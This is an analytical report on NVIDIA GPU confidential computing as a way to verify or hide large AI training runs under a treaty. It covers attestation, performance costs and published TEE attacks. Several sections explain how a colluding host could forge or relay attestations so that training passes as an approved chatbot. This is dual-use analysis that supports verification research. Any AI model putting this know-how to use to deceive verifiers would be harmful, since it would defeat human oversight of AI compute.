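NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a model developer can withhold the decryption key until the attestation checks pass:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and builds an image, a file containing all the software with which the virtual machine will start. It gives the decryption key to a key service, along with rules for releasing it.
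2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from that image and assigns the GPUs to it.
3. The attestation verifier sends a fresh nonce. Software in the virtual machine returns evidence about the CPU, the GPUs and the image.
4. The attestation verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected software and disabled security features.
5. The key service sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

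If the operator starts a different image or leaves confidential mode off, it still has the encrypted weights but never gets the key. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not count even a confidential virtual machine as confidential computing if it lacks attestation.

A virtual machine can also generate its own storage key and lock the key to the machine's measured state, so it doesn't need an outside key service. CENSUS notes that nobody outside could then revoke the key. With a key service, the developer can refuse the next request for the key.

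In NVIDIA's design, the developer sets the rules, which serve its own interests. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the developer among the threats the design does not protect against. If the developer approved an image containing a training program, the key service would release the key to it. A treaty verifier who learned of the release would know that the developer had approved the software, but not whether the software complied with the treaty.

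### Attesting a machine and attesting a workload

Many confidential virtual machines start from a general-purpose image containing an operating system, drivers and tools for running other programs. The customer adds the workload afterwards. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, attestation then covers the image but not the applications added to it, and many machines may have identical measurements. An administrator who can log in remotely can also make unmeasured changes.

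Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* reports that, in the company's own system, two completely different groups of programs running on the same confidential virtual machine produce the same attestation. This is because the launch measurements cover only the software present when the machine started. One group could be serving a chatbot while the other trains a new model.

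To attest the workload, the customer has to build a virtual machine that measures the application before starting it and prevents anything else from running. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an image with remote login through SSH disabled and no administrator command line. The key service must not release any production keys until the image's hash is on record. Confidential AI goes further and ties each key to a particular program and its startup settings. Those settings matter because the same AI software can often do quite different jobs under different settings.

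Measuring the program still doesn't identify the model it runs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that someone also has to measure the model file, which it calls "an engineering commitment not all deployments make today". *PAL\*M* (2026) presents research software that runs inside a TDX virtual machine and measures models, datasets and operations such as training or inference. The software puts these measurements in the CPU's report, together with evidence from the GPU. This is a step towards *workload certificates*, signed statements that given code, run on given inputs, produced a given model or output.

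Attestation has two limitations even when the virtual machine is carefully measured. First, the measurements mainly describe the machine's state at launch, so the consortium warns that attestation will not detect someone who exploits a bug in the program later. Second, a hash is informative only to someone who knows what was hashed. If the customer keeps its program secret, a treaty verifier can confirm that the same program runs on every server, but not whether it trains models.

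### Who can obtain the reports

By default, the customer gets the GPU's attestation reports. The driver inside the customer's virtual machine requests them, and the customer can check them there or send them to an outside service. In NVIDIA's reference configuration, the host has no NVIDIA driver while the GPU is assigned to the virtual machine, so the operator probably has no ordinary way to request a GPU report during the rental.

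Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the operator's host attest the hardware before it starts the hypervisor, and that the customer repeat the check inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA also offers operators a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which it says uses confidential computing to verify the integrity of GPUs. A summary on daily.dev lists the service as supporting the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. These checks could help an operator show a treaty verifier that it has genuine GPUs with approved firmware, but they would not show what its customers do with them.

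A third party normally needs the customer's help to check an attestation report. The customer can forward a report without invalidating its signature, and the recipient can get the reference values to compare it against from a public NVIDIA service. To be sure that the report is recent, though, the third party has to choose the nonce, and software in the customer's virtual machine has to respond to it. An operator could make this cooperation a condition of the rental and cut off customers who refuse.

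NVIDIA already receives some of this information. Its terms allow it to collect attestation data, and possibly IP addresses and unique GPU identities, from customers who use its attestation services. Intel's service can check GPU evidence locally, but it must still get reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA may therefore have a partial record of which GPUs have been attested and when.

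### What reports from 8,000 GPUs would settle

Suppose the customer who rented 8,000 GPUs for a chatbot cooperates with a treaty verifier. Each of its 1,000 servers returns a combined report covering one confidential virtual machine and eight GPUs. The reports all contain nonces that the verifier chose, and nobody has forged or relayed any of them. How much the verifier can conclude from them depends mostly on the virtual machine's image.

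| Question | General-purpose image | Image built to measure the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Are these 8,000 different, genuine NVIDIA GPUs? | Yes | Yes |
| Are they in confidential mode with approved firmware? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the virtual machines start with a known image? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the chatbot program running? | Unknown | Yes, if the treaty verifier can identify the measured program |
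| Which AI model is loaded? | Unknown | Known only if the image also measures the weights |
| Are the GPUs training a model? | Unknown | No, if the measured program can only do inference and nobody has exploited it |
| What happens to the chatbot's answers? | Unknown | Usually unknown |
| Does the operator have other, undeclared GPUs? | Unknown | Unknown |

With the general-purpose image, the reports don't help test the chatbot claim. The 8,000 GPU reports contain 512,000 measurement records, none of which has to change if the customer trains a model instead. The reports would still help count chips, because the unique device numbers prevent the same GPU from being counted twice.

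An image built to measure the workload could provide strong evidence that a server is running a chatbot and not training a model, if the treaty verifier had examined the program and confirmed that it can't train. The customer might still save the chatbot's answers and use them to train another model elsewhere.

The evidence also goes out of date. A customer could pass every check on the first day, restart the virtual machines that night with a training program, and train for the remaining 29 days of the 30-day rental. To catch this, the treaty verifier would have to send new nonces at times the customer couldn't predict and treat a missing answer as a reason to investigate.

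## Can a frontier-scale workload run this way, and at what cost?

To hide an 8,000-GPU training run, a customer needs protection inside each server and on the network between servers. NVIDIA can now protect eight GPUs as one unit, and in tests on real hardware this slowed training on a single server by 10% to 32%. The effect of protecting the network is less certain, because the main public benchmarks all use only one server.

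### From one GPU to a rack of 72

NVIDIA first released GPU confidential computing in 2023, with one H100 per confidential virtual machine. That is too small for frontier training. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, but an H100 has 80 GB of memory. GPUs in this mode also can't exchange data directly with each other.

NVIDIA's next step, *Protected PCIe* mode, puts all eight H100s or H200s in a server into one confidential virtual machine, along with the four switch chips that connect them. The driver still encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA left data moving between GPUs over NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. The mode relies instead on giving one customer all the GPUs and switches. Someone with physical access who managed to tap the links could read the data.

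Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic, but customers couldn't use this at first because NVIDIA's August 2025 release still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted NVLink.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this mode on a B300 server. The operator can divide the server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and different customers can share the switches because the traffic between GPUs is encrypted. However, the attestation evidence doesn't yet cover the software that controls the switches or the routes it sets up, so the customer has to trust the operator for both.

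Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference*, the 2025 performance study, reports that it does. So do Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, although they measured speed and did not test any security features. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say the memory stays unencrypted, as on the H100. Yin and Wang agree with Verma and Drean but rely on Gu and colleagues, who tested an H100.

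Plaintext seems more likely. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200.

NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a "unified security domain". VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA says the design protects GPU memory, but that could mean encryption or access control like the H100's.

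It is unclear whether customers can use the 72-GPU confidential mode yet. In October 2026, Sina listed newly supported systems, including the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and eight-GPU Rubin servers, but not Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA's product page doesn't name a customer running it.

| Hardware and mode | GPUs protected together | Traffic between those GPUs | GPU memory | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
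| H100 or H200, single GPU | 1 | None | Plaintext | Since 2023 |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext | Plaintext | By August 2025 |
| B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Probably plaintext | Single GPU (B200) by August 2025, eight by July 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Protected, method unclear | Announced January 2026, customer use unclear |

### Confidential Bare Metal

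The modes above use a confidential virtual machine. With Confidential Bare Metal, the AI developer instead runs the whole server and uses attestation to check the hardware. NVIDIA says this keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary".

At the October 2026 launch, Google Cloud extended support to its A4X Max machines, which use the Grace Blackwell version of the 72-GPU rack. Sina also names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA confidential computing, but doesn't say whether they offer the bare-metal version. Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo sell certified systems, so a company could also buy its own.

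This option matters for large training runs because customers who rent bare-metal servers previously had to add virtual machines to get confidential computing. Now they can keep a setup closer to their usual one.

The operator's staff still have physical access to the server, and NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how the bare-metal version protects main memory from them. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of virtual machines, so it isn't clear what protects memory when the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware. Sina mentions hardware isolation, attestation and access controls, without further detail. A customer would need to know how memory is protected before relying on the bare-metal version to keep data from a government that controls the building.

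### Traffic between servers

In a large training run, each server works on different text and calculates *gradients*, numbers that show how to adjust the model's weights. At every training step, often thousands of times a day, the servers combine their gradients so that they all make the same update.

NVLink encryption protects traffic only within a server, or within a rack for NVL72. With 72 GPUs per rack, the 8,000-GPU run would still need 112 racks, connected by InfiniBand or Ethernet.

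Normally, a network card can read gradients straight from GPU memory using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. The gradients have to take a longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts them and writes them to the staging buffer.
2. The driver decrypts them inside the confidential virtual machine.
3. Software in the virtual machine encrypts them again and passes them to the network card.
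4. The receiving server does the same in reverse.

The customer's own network encryption protects traffic between servers. It can keep the contents secret, but the CPU has to do much more work. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

A rough calculation shows how large the bottleneck could be. Suppose the 8,000 GPUs train a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 million tokens per step, with a full copy of the weights in each server. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, as before, the arithmetic for one step takes

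6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.1 seconds.

The gradients take up 140 GB. If the eight GPUs in a server share the work, each handles 17.5 GB and sends about twice that, 35 GB, to combine it with the other servers' results. Large clusters commonly have a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, which could send this in 0.7 seconds. Most of that time could overlap with the arithmetic.

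Yin and Wang measured transfers between the CPU and an H200 at about 10 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 55 in normal mode. At the slower speed, moving 35 GB takes 3.5 seconds, which is longer than the arithmetic takes. Even if the transfers overlapped perfectly with the arithmetic, each step would take about two-thirds longer than in normal mode.

The customer could reduce this slowdown by using larger batches or combining gradients less often. Yin and Wang also raised a B300's transfer speed from 11 to 34 GB per second by running several processes at once. The network would probably slow a large confidential run considerably, but it wouldn't prevent one.

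New hardware standards, TEE-I/O and TDISP, let a confidential virtual machine treat an attached device as part of its trusted area, with hardware encrypting the connection between them. Verma and Drean expect this to remove the staging buffer once the Linux kernel and other software support it. NVIDIA may also have lifted the GPUDirect restriction since August 2025. But Yin and Wang, writing in mid-2026, left GPUDirect and networks between servers for future work, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers either.

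### Why inference tests give such different answers

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. In a test of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, Yin and Wang found that a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU.

The CPU gives the GPU work by launching *kernels*, small programs that each do one piece of the calculation. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 in normal mode. When they ran a small language model with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, each step needed about 185 launches. The slower launches added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, making it about 50% longer.

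Software can avoid most kernel launches by recording a sequence of kernels once and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long with separate launches, but only 1.04 times as long when they recorded and replayed the whole step.

Another delay comes when the GPU returns each new token to the CPU. Normally the CPU can prepare the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy can block the CPU until it finishes, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang, another serving program, move the copy to a separate worker so that the main program can continue.

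These software differences explain much of the range in the published results. The H100 study in the table below is *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

| Test | Hardware | Model and setup | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | Latency up 21%, throughput down 15% |
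| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | Latency up 27–30%, throughput down 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | Throughput down 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | Throughput down about 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models, vLLM | Throughput down 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | Time per token up 49–118% |
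| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | Throughput down 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed, measured in confidential mode. Dividing by the normal speed gives losses of 15% and 17%, which are easier to compare with the other tests.

They also found a larger slowdown for the larger model, whereas Verma and Drean generally found that larger models slow down less. This may be because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B, so the fixed delays would make up a larger share of the total time.

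NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. The average loss across the 14 settings in its table is about 4%, so 96% would be a better summary of its results. NVIDIA tested a very large model in steady use, on software it had modified for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid got similar results after tuning, so the figure is believable under those conditions. Customers can't use it to predict performance with standard software or during training.

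NVIDIA also says that many workloads need no code changes. They may run unchanged, but these tests suggest that getting close to full speed often takes some work. The CPU–GPU connection has been a known problem for years. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that identified it as an important source of delay on Hopper GPUs, and a 2025 study in which switching between models took longer in confidential mode.

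Steady-state tests also leave out the time needed to load a model. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the default software, but 8.4 seconds after redesigning the loader. Either delay is minor for a chatbot that runs for weeks, but loading time matters more to a company that frequently switches models.

Several of these researchers, including Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, work for companies that offer confidential computing. They have an interest in making it look practical, although they also published some of the worst results. Many of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between them don't mean much.

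### How much slower is training?

Lee and colleagues reported the most alarming training results. They trained several models on four GPUs and found that confidential computing made each step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

The GPUs in their test combined gradients by passing pieces around a ring. Each transfer needs encryption at one end and decryption at the other. With *n* GPUs and *k* rounds of combining per step, each GPU has to perform

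4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption or decryption operations. GPT-2-XL needed 142 rounds, so four GPUs meant 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. When the researchers sent the gradients in fewer, larger pieces, the step was only about three times as long as in normal mode.

These figures probably overstate the slowdown on current hardware. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. They checked it against a single confidential H100, so they couldn't test the traffic between GPUs. Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt that traffic. Blackwell does, but Verma and Drean found that large transfers still ran at 89% of their normal speed. GPT-2-XL was also an extreme case, because each GPU processed only one example at a time and had little arithmetic to do between exchanges.

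Later tests used NVIDIA's actual confidential mode, with eight GPUs in one server:

| Test | Hardware | Training | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Two in-house models with 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
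| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |

LoRA adapts a model by training only a small set of added weights. This requires less arithmetic per step, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. Training a frontier model from scratch updates all the weights and keeps the GPUs busy, so the lower performance losses are probably a better guide to it.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but that can't be the whole explanation in general. Verma and Drean saw similar losses on H200s, which don't encrypt this traffic. They found that every exchange between GPUs took about 10 microseconds longer in confidential mode on both GPU generations. They attribute the delay to NVIDIA's closed firmware but couldn't identify the exact cause.

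If the example run would take 30 days in normal mode, a throughput loss of 10% to 32% would lengthen it to between 33 and 44 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the bill would rise from $11.5 million to between $12.8 million and $17 million. These estimates exclude any slowdown from the network between servers. The difference would matter to a company trying to save money, but it probably wouldn't stop a developer or government with a strong reason to hide what it was training.

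### Could someone hide a large training run today?

A customer with 1,000 eight-GPU servers could already run each one as a confidential virtual machine and encrypt the traffic between them. If the protection worked as designed, the operator couldn't read the training data, the program or the weights. Training would be slower, and the customer would need to solve engineering problems that nobody appears to have documented at this scale.

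Reinforcement learning on language models would be easier to hide than some other kinds of training, because much of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from. Separate servers can do this without constantly exchanging gradients, so it depends less on the network. Well-tuned inference also loses only a few percent of its speed in confidential mode.

There doesn't seem to be any public report of a developer training a frontier model from scratch in confidential mode. The largest training job Verma and Drean mention is one in which Tinfoil and a company called Workshop Labs further trained Kimi K2-Thinking, an existing model with about a trillion parameters. Verma and Drean don't say how many GPUs the job used.

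The best-known deployments, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, are for inference. Cohere's Model Vault uses confidential computing to hide clients' data from Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no one has done a large training run in confidential mode, since a developer that used the mode for secrecy would have little reason to announce it.

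## Can someone who holds the hardware break the protection or forge an attestation?

A developer that hides a training run in confidential mode relies on machines that someone else may control for years. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the processor's half of the protection, once with a device built from $159 of parts, so a determined operator may be able to read a workload. Some of the same flaws let whoever runs a machine forge its attestation, which is the bigger problem for a treaty.

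### Why server memory is the weak point

An operator can open its own servers at any time, and a government can order it to. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors design server chips on the assumption that the operator provides physical security, even though many customers use these chips because they don't want to trust the operator.

The easiest part to attack is the server's main memory. Traffic between the CPU and an H100 uses a new initialization vector for every message, so the same data never looks the same twice. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP has no equivalent. Its output depends only on the key, the address and the data:

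C = E(K, address, data).

While the key stays the same, identical data at the same address gives identical ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise the repeats. The processor also can't detect whether the memory holds the latest data or an old copy, because both decrypt correctly.

Intel's SGX for personal computers had defences against both problems, but Intel dropped them from its server chips to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it can't fix the encryption in existing chips with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a fix in new hardware.

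### Attacks that need physical access

Researchers carried out the four attacks below by placing an interposer between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are generations of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Data obtained | False attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Attestation signing key | Yes, using the stolen key |
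| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | SGX memory, which the attacker could also alter | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation signing key, and secret keys from customers' programs | Yes, on Intel, using the stolen key |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 | Memory of a TDX virtual machine | Yes, on TDX |

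These prices are much lower than experts used to assume. Chuang and colleagues, who tapped a server's memory with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools, report that earlier research put the cost at about $170,000. The figures for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, also puts its cost below 50 euros. None of these figures includes the researchers' time, which was probably the largest expense.

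TEE.fail is the most worrying of the 2025 attacks because the Intel machine had fully trusted, up-to-date status. A verifier would have had no reason to reject attestation reports signed with the stolen key.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one brief visit to the server, during which someone installs an interposer. The attacker can then do the rest through the host's software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first interposer attack to interfere with DDR5 memory instead of only observing it. The researchers also published the board designs and attack code, so the next team will have much less work to do.

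Intel responded to the three 2025 attacks by saying that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the DDR5 attack extends to its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but still treats it as out of scope. AMD takes the same view of TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues. The DDRop team notified both companies before publishing.

Because vendors exclude these attacks, customers who check only CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, can miss them. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) note in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* that neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has a CVE entry.

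### Attacks from the host's own software

Other attacks need control of the server's software but no device on the memory connection. The BIOS in this table is the firmware that starts the server.

| Attack | Product affected | Control needed | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips | Privileged access to the host | Ability to run code inside a victim's virtual machine | Entry in CVE |
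| TDXRay (April 2026) | Intel TDX | Hypervisor and operating system | Sensitive data inferred from memory access patterns | Customers can protect their own software |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | Ability to read and alter memory, forged attestation | Fix issued |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Processor state and a disk-encryption key | Processor update dated August, server firmware due in November |
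| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Ability to read and alter memory, forged attestation | Security firmware dated August, server firmware due in December |

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, gained full read and write access to a victim's memory without touching the hardware. Some of the same researchers gained similar access with Mior, an attack that exploits a separate flaw and worked in all 1,000 attempts. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that they tested Mior on only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, although they think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable. Mior uses an attached device, which can be a graphics card, something an operator of AI servers could easily find.

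The evidence for some of the other attacks is less direct. The Skyfall team altered its test virtual machine to make the disk-encryption key easier to capture, though it says a real attacker could use another technique. *TDXRay* (2026) infers data from how a program uses memory. The researchers still thought the risk serious enough to notify Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Intel replies in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that customers can prevent the attack by following its guidance on writing software. Customers would have to do this themselves, and they may not know which parts of a large AI program leak information.

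Unlike the memory weaknesses, most of these flaws have fixes. The operator has to install the fixes for AMD's servers, but it can't easily hide that it hasn't. Sakurai notes that a processor's attestation key changes with each security update, so an attestation verifier can reject machines that still use an old key. This process protects customers only after someone has found the flaw and told the vendor. StackWarp affected five generations of AMD chips before researchers disclosed it.

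### Does the GPU's protection fall too?

None of these teams broke the GPU itself. But the GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine, which, as Gu and colleagues point out, has full authority to configure the chip. An attacker who compromises that virtual machine doesn't need to get through the GPU's firewalls.

Chuang and colleagues used an Intel key they had stolen to pass off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, without any hardware protection and still passed NVIDIA's checks.

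The H100 itself has a smaller weakness. Gu and colleagues found that some of the information used to manage commands between the driver and the GPU System Processor is neither encrypted nor protected against changes. A hostile host may be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but it can't forge them this way. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the management information too. They did not show that a host could use this weakness to steal a model.

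### What an operator could read

An operator that broke into a confidential virtual machine could take the model's weights, the training program and whatever data was passing through. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each of the 1,000 servers held a full copy of the weights, so the operator would need to break into only one to get the whole model. Stealing a larger model split across several servers would take more work.

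De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another customer's virtual machine only when TDX was in its default memory protection mode, *logical integrity*. A stronger optional mode, *cryptographic integrity*, blocks that attack. A customer worried about its operator should ask for the stronger mode, although TEE.fail shows that an interposer can obtain secrets in other ways.

### What a host could forge

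Suppose the operator and the customer are working together, perhaps because the same government controls both, so they have no need to steal the workload. They want a treaty verifier to believe that their 8,000 GPUs are running an approved chatbot when the GPUs are training a model.

With DDRop, the attacker could start a virtual machine containing the training program and make the processor sign a report with the chatbot image's measurement. The stronger TDX mode doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is tampering with its own virtual machine. The GPUs could be genuine and in confidential mode, so their reports would also pass. The treaty verifier's fresh nonces wouldn't help, because real hardware would include them in its signed reports.

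At $159 each, devices for all 1,000 servers would cost about $159,000 in parts, roughly 1.4% of the $11.5 million rental bill in the earlier example. Installing them would be tedious and hard to hide from visiting inspectors, but a government could afford the parts.

A host with a stolen signing key would not need a device in every server, but Intel's certificate ties the key to the identity number of the processor it came from. If the host signed 1,000 reports with one stolen key, they would all appear to come from the same processor, and a treaty verifier that compared the numbers would notice. To avoid detection, the host would have to steal a key from every processor it wanted to imitate.

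These attacks would undermine the evidence about the workload more than the GPU count. None of the published attacks extracted a GPU's identity key, so 8,000 valid reports with different device numbers would still be good evidence of 8,000 genuine GPUs. The reports wouldn't show what those GPUs were doing or which building they were in.

Companies are responding to the physical attacks by checking who owns a machine. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a special attestation key, and Intel has a system in which the owner signs a certificate for each machine. Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, does something similar for several vendors' processors and adds only about 5 milliseconds to each check. These systems can assure a customer that its virtual machine is in a well-known company's data centre, but they don't help when the owner is the suspect. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can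 physically access the organisation's own machines, and a host state could have that access.

### Relaying a genuine attestation

A dishonest host may not need to break the hardware if it can get a genuine attestation report from another machine. In July 2026 the press reported such a flaw in *attested TLS*, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. Because of the flaw, a customer can check a legitimate server's attestation and still unknowingly send encrypted data to a malicious server.

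SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and found that none prevented such relays. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. Sardar and colleagues also list Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, as affected. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports that the company Trail of Bits missed the problem in an earlier security review of Meta's system.

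The attack needs no special hardware, but vuln.today's *Cocos Ai CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists it as highly complex and requiring local access, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Some versions of the attack also require the attacker to have the legitimate server's private key. A successful attacker gets the customer's data without obtaining the processor's attestation key or breaking the GPU's protection, because the data never reaches the protected GPU.

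The affected vendors and standards bodies have acknowledged the attacks. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw is in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation itself. This seems right, although Anjuna is a vendor with an interest in that conclusion. Sardar and colleagues trace the problem to accepting evidence before the server has proved its identity, and favour attestation after the connection is established. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another repair, which holds back the customer's data until the origin of the server's temporary connection key has been checked.

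A better protocol would protect a customer from a malicious go-between, but even a secure connection to a genuine machine wouldn't show a treaty verifier where that machine is. A host could keep a few compliant servers to provide attestations while its other servers did something else. To prevent this, the verifier would need a list of every processor and GPU at the site and would have to demand a separate attestation from each.

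### What the vendor could do

The attacks described so far assume that the chip's manufacturer is honest. NVIDIA controls the root certificate behind every GPU report, signs the GPU's firmware and publishes the reference values that attestation verifiers use. Intel and AMD have similar roles for their processors. Sakurai notes that the vendor of a trusted execution environment knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it.

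A compromised or coerced vendor could use this position in several ways:

- It could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, so that software imitating a GPU would pass attestation.
- It could sign firmware that leaks data and publish matching reference values, making the firmware look approved.
- It could sign a false report with a real chip's key, if it had kept a copy.
- It could revoke the certificates of honest machines, making their reports fail.

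The second option carries some risk for the vendor, since customers would see a new firmware version and some might examine it. A false report for a single target would be much harder to detect. Because the vendor could forge reports, a state caught cheating by a genuine report could also claim that the vendor forged it.

Mistakes can give outsiders some of the same power. In February 2025 Google found that AMD used an insecure hash to check the signatures on *microcode*, the low-level instructions that control a processor. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, this let malicious microcode load on machines using SEV-SNP.

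A vendor could also build a hidden weakness into the chip. None of the flaws described here appears to be deliberate, but a competent saboteur would try to make a backdoor look like an ordinary bug. Outsiders have few ways to rule one out. Most of NVIDIA's confidential computing system is closed, and even Google, when it reviewed Intel's TDX 1.5, couldn't examine the source code of a component called MCHECK because it wasn't available. The review also left out attacks based on memory access patterns, which TDXRay later used.

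Outsiders sometimes find ways around the secrecy. The project page *SKYFALL*, for example, describes an attack that researchers used to recover decrypted AMD microcode. But even complete source code would describe only the intended design. Someone would still have to show that the factory built the chip that way, and destructively examining one chip provides little evidence about others.

### An employee compared with a state

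An ordinary cloud administrator who is curious about a customer probably can't get past the protection on an up-to-date machine. Some of the software attacks needed only administrator access, but they worked only until the operator installed the fixes. For DDRop, a technician who can open the server also needs control of its software. One person at a small company might have both kinds of access, while at a large cloud provider the attack might take two people working together. Whoever tried it would also need considerable skill, even with published designs for the device, and would risk being fired if a colleague found it.

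A state that hosts the machines has none of these difficulties. It can order the operator to provide both kinds of access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the ways an attacker could install their device. The state can also intercept servers during delivery and practise on identical machines. Academic teams published at least nine breaks of processor protection between the autumn of 2025 and November 2026, so a well-funded intelligence agency probably knows of others.

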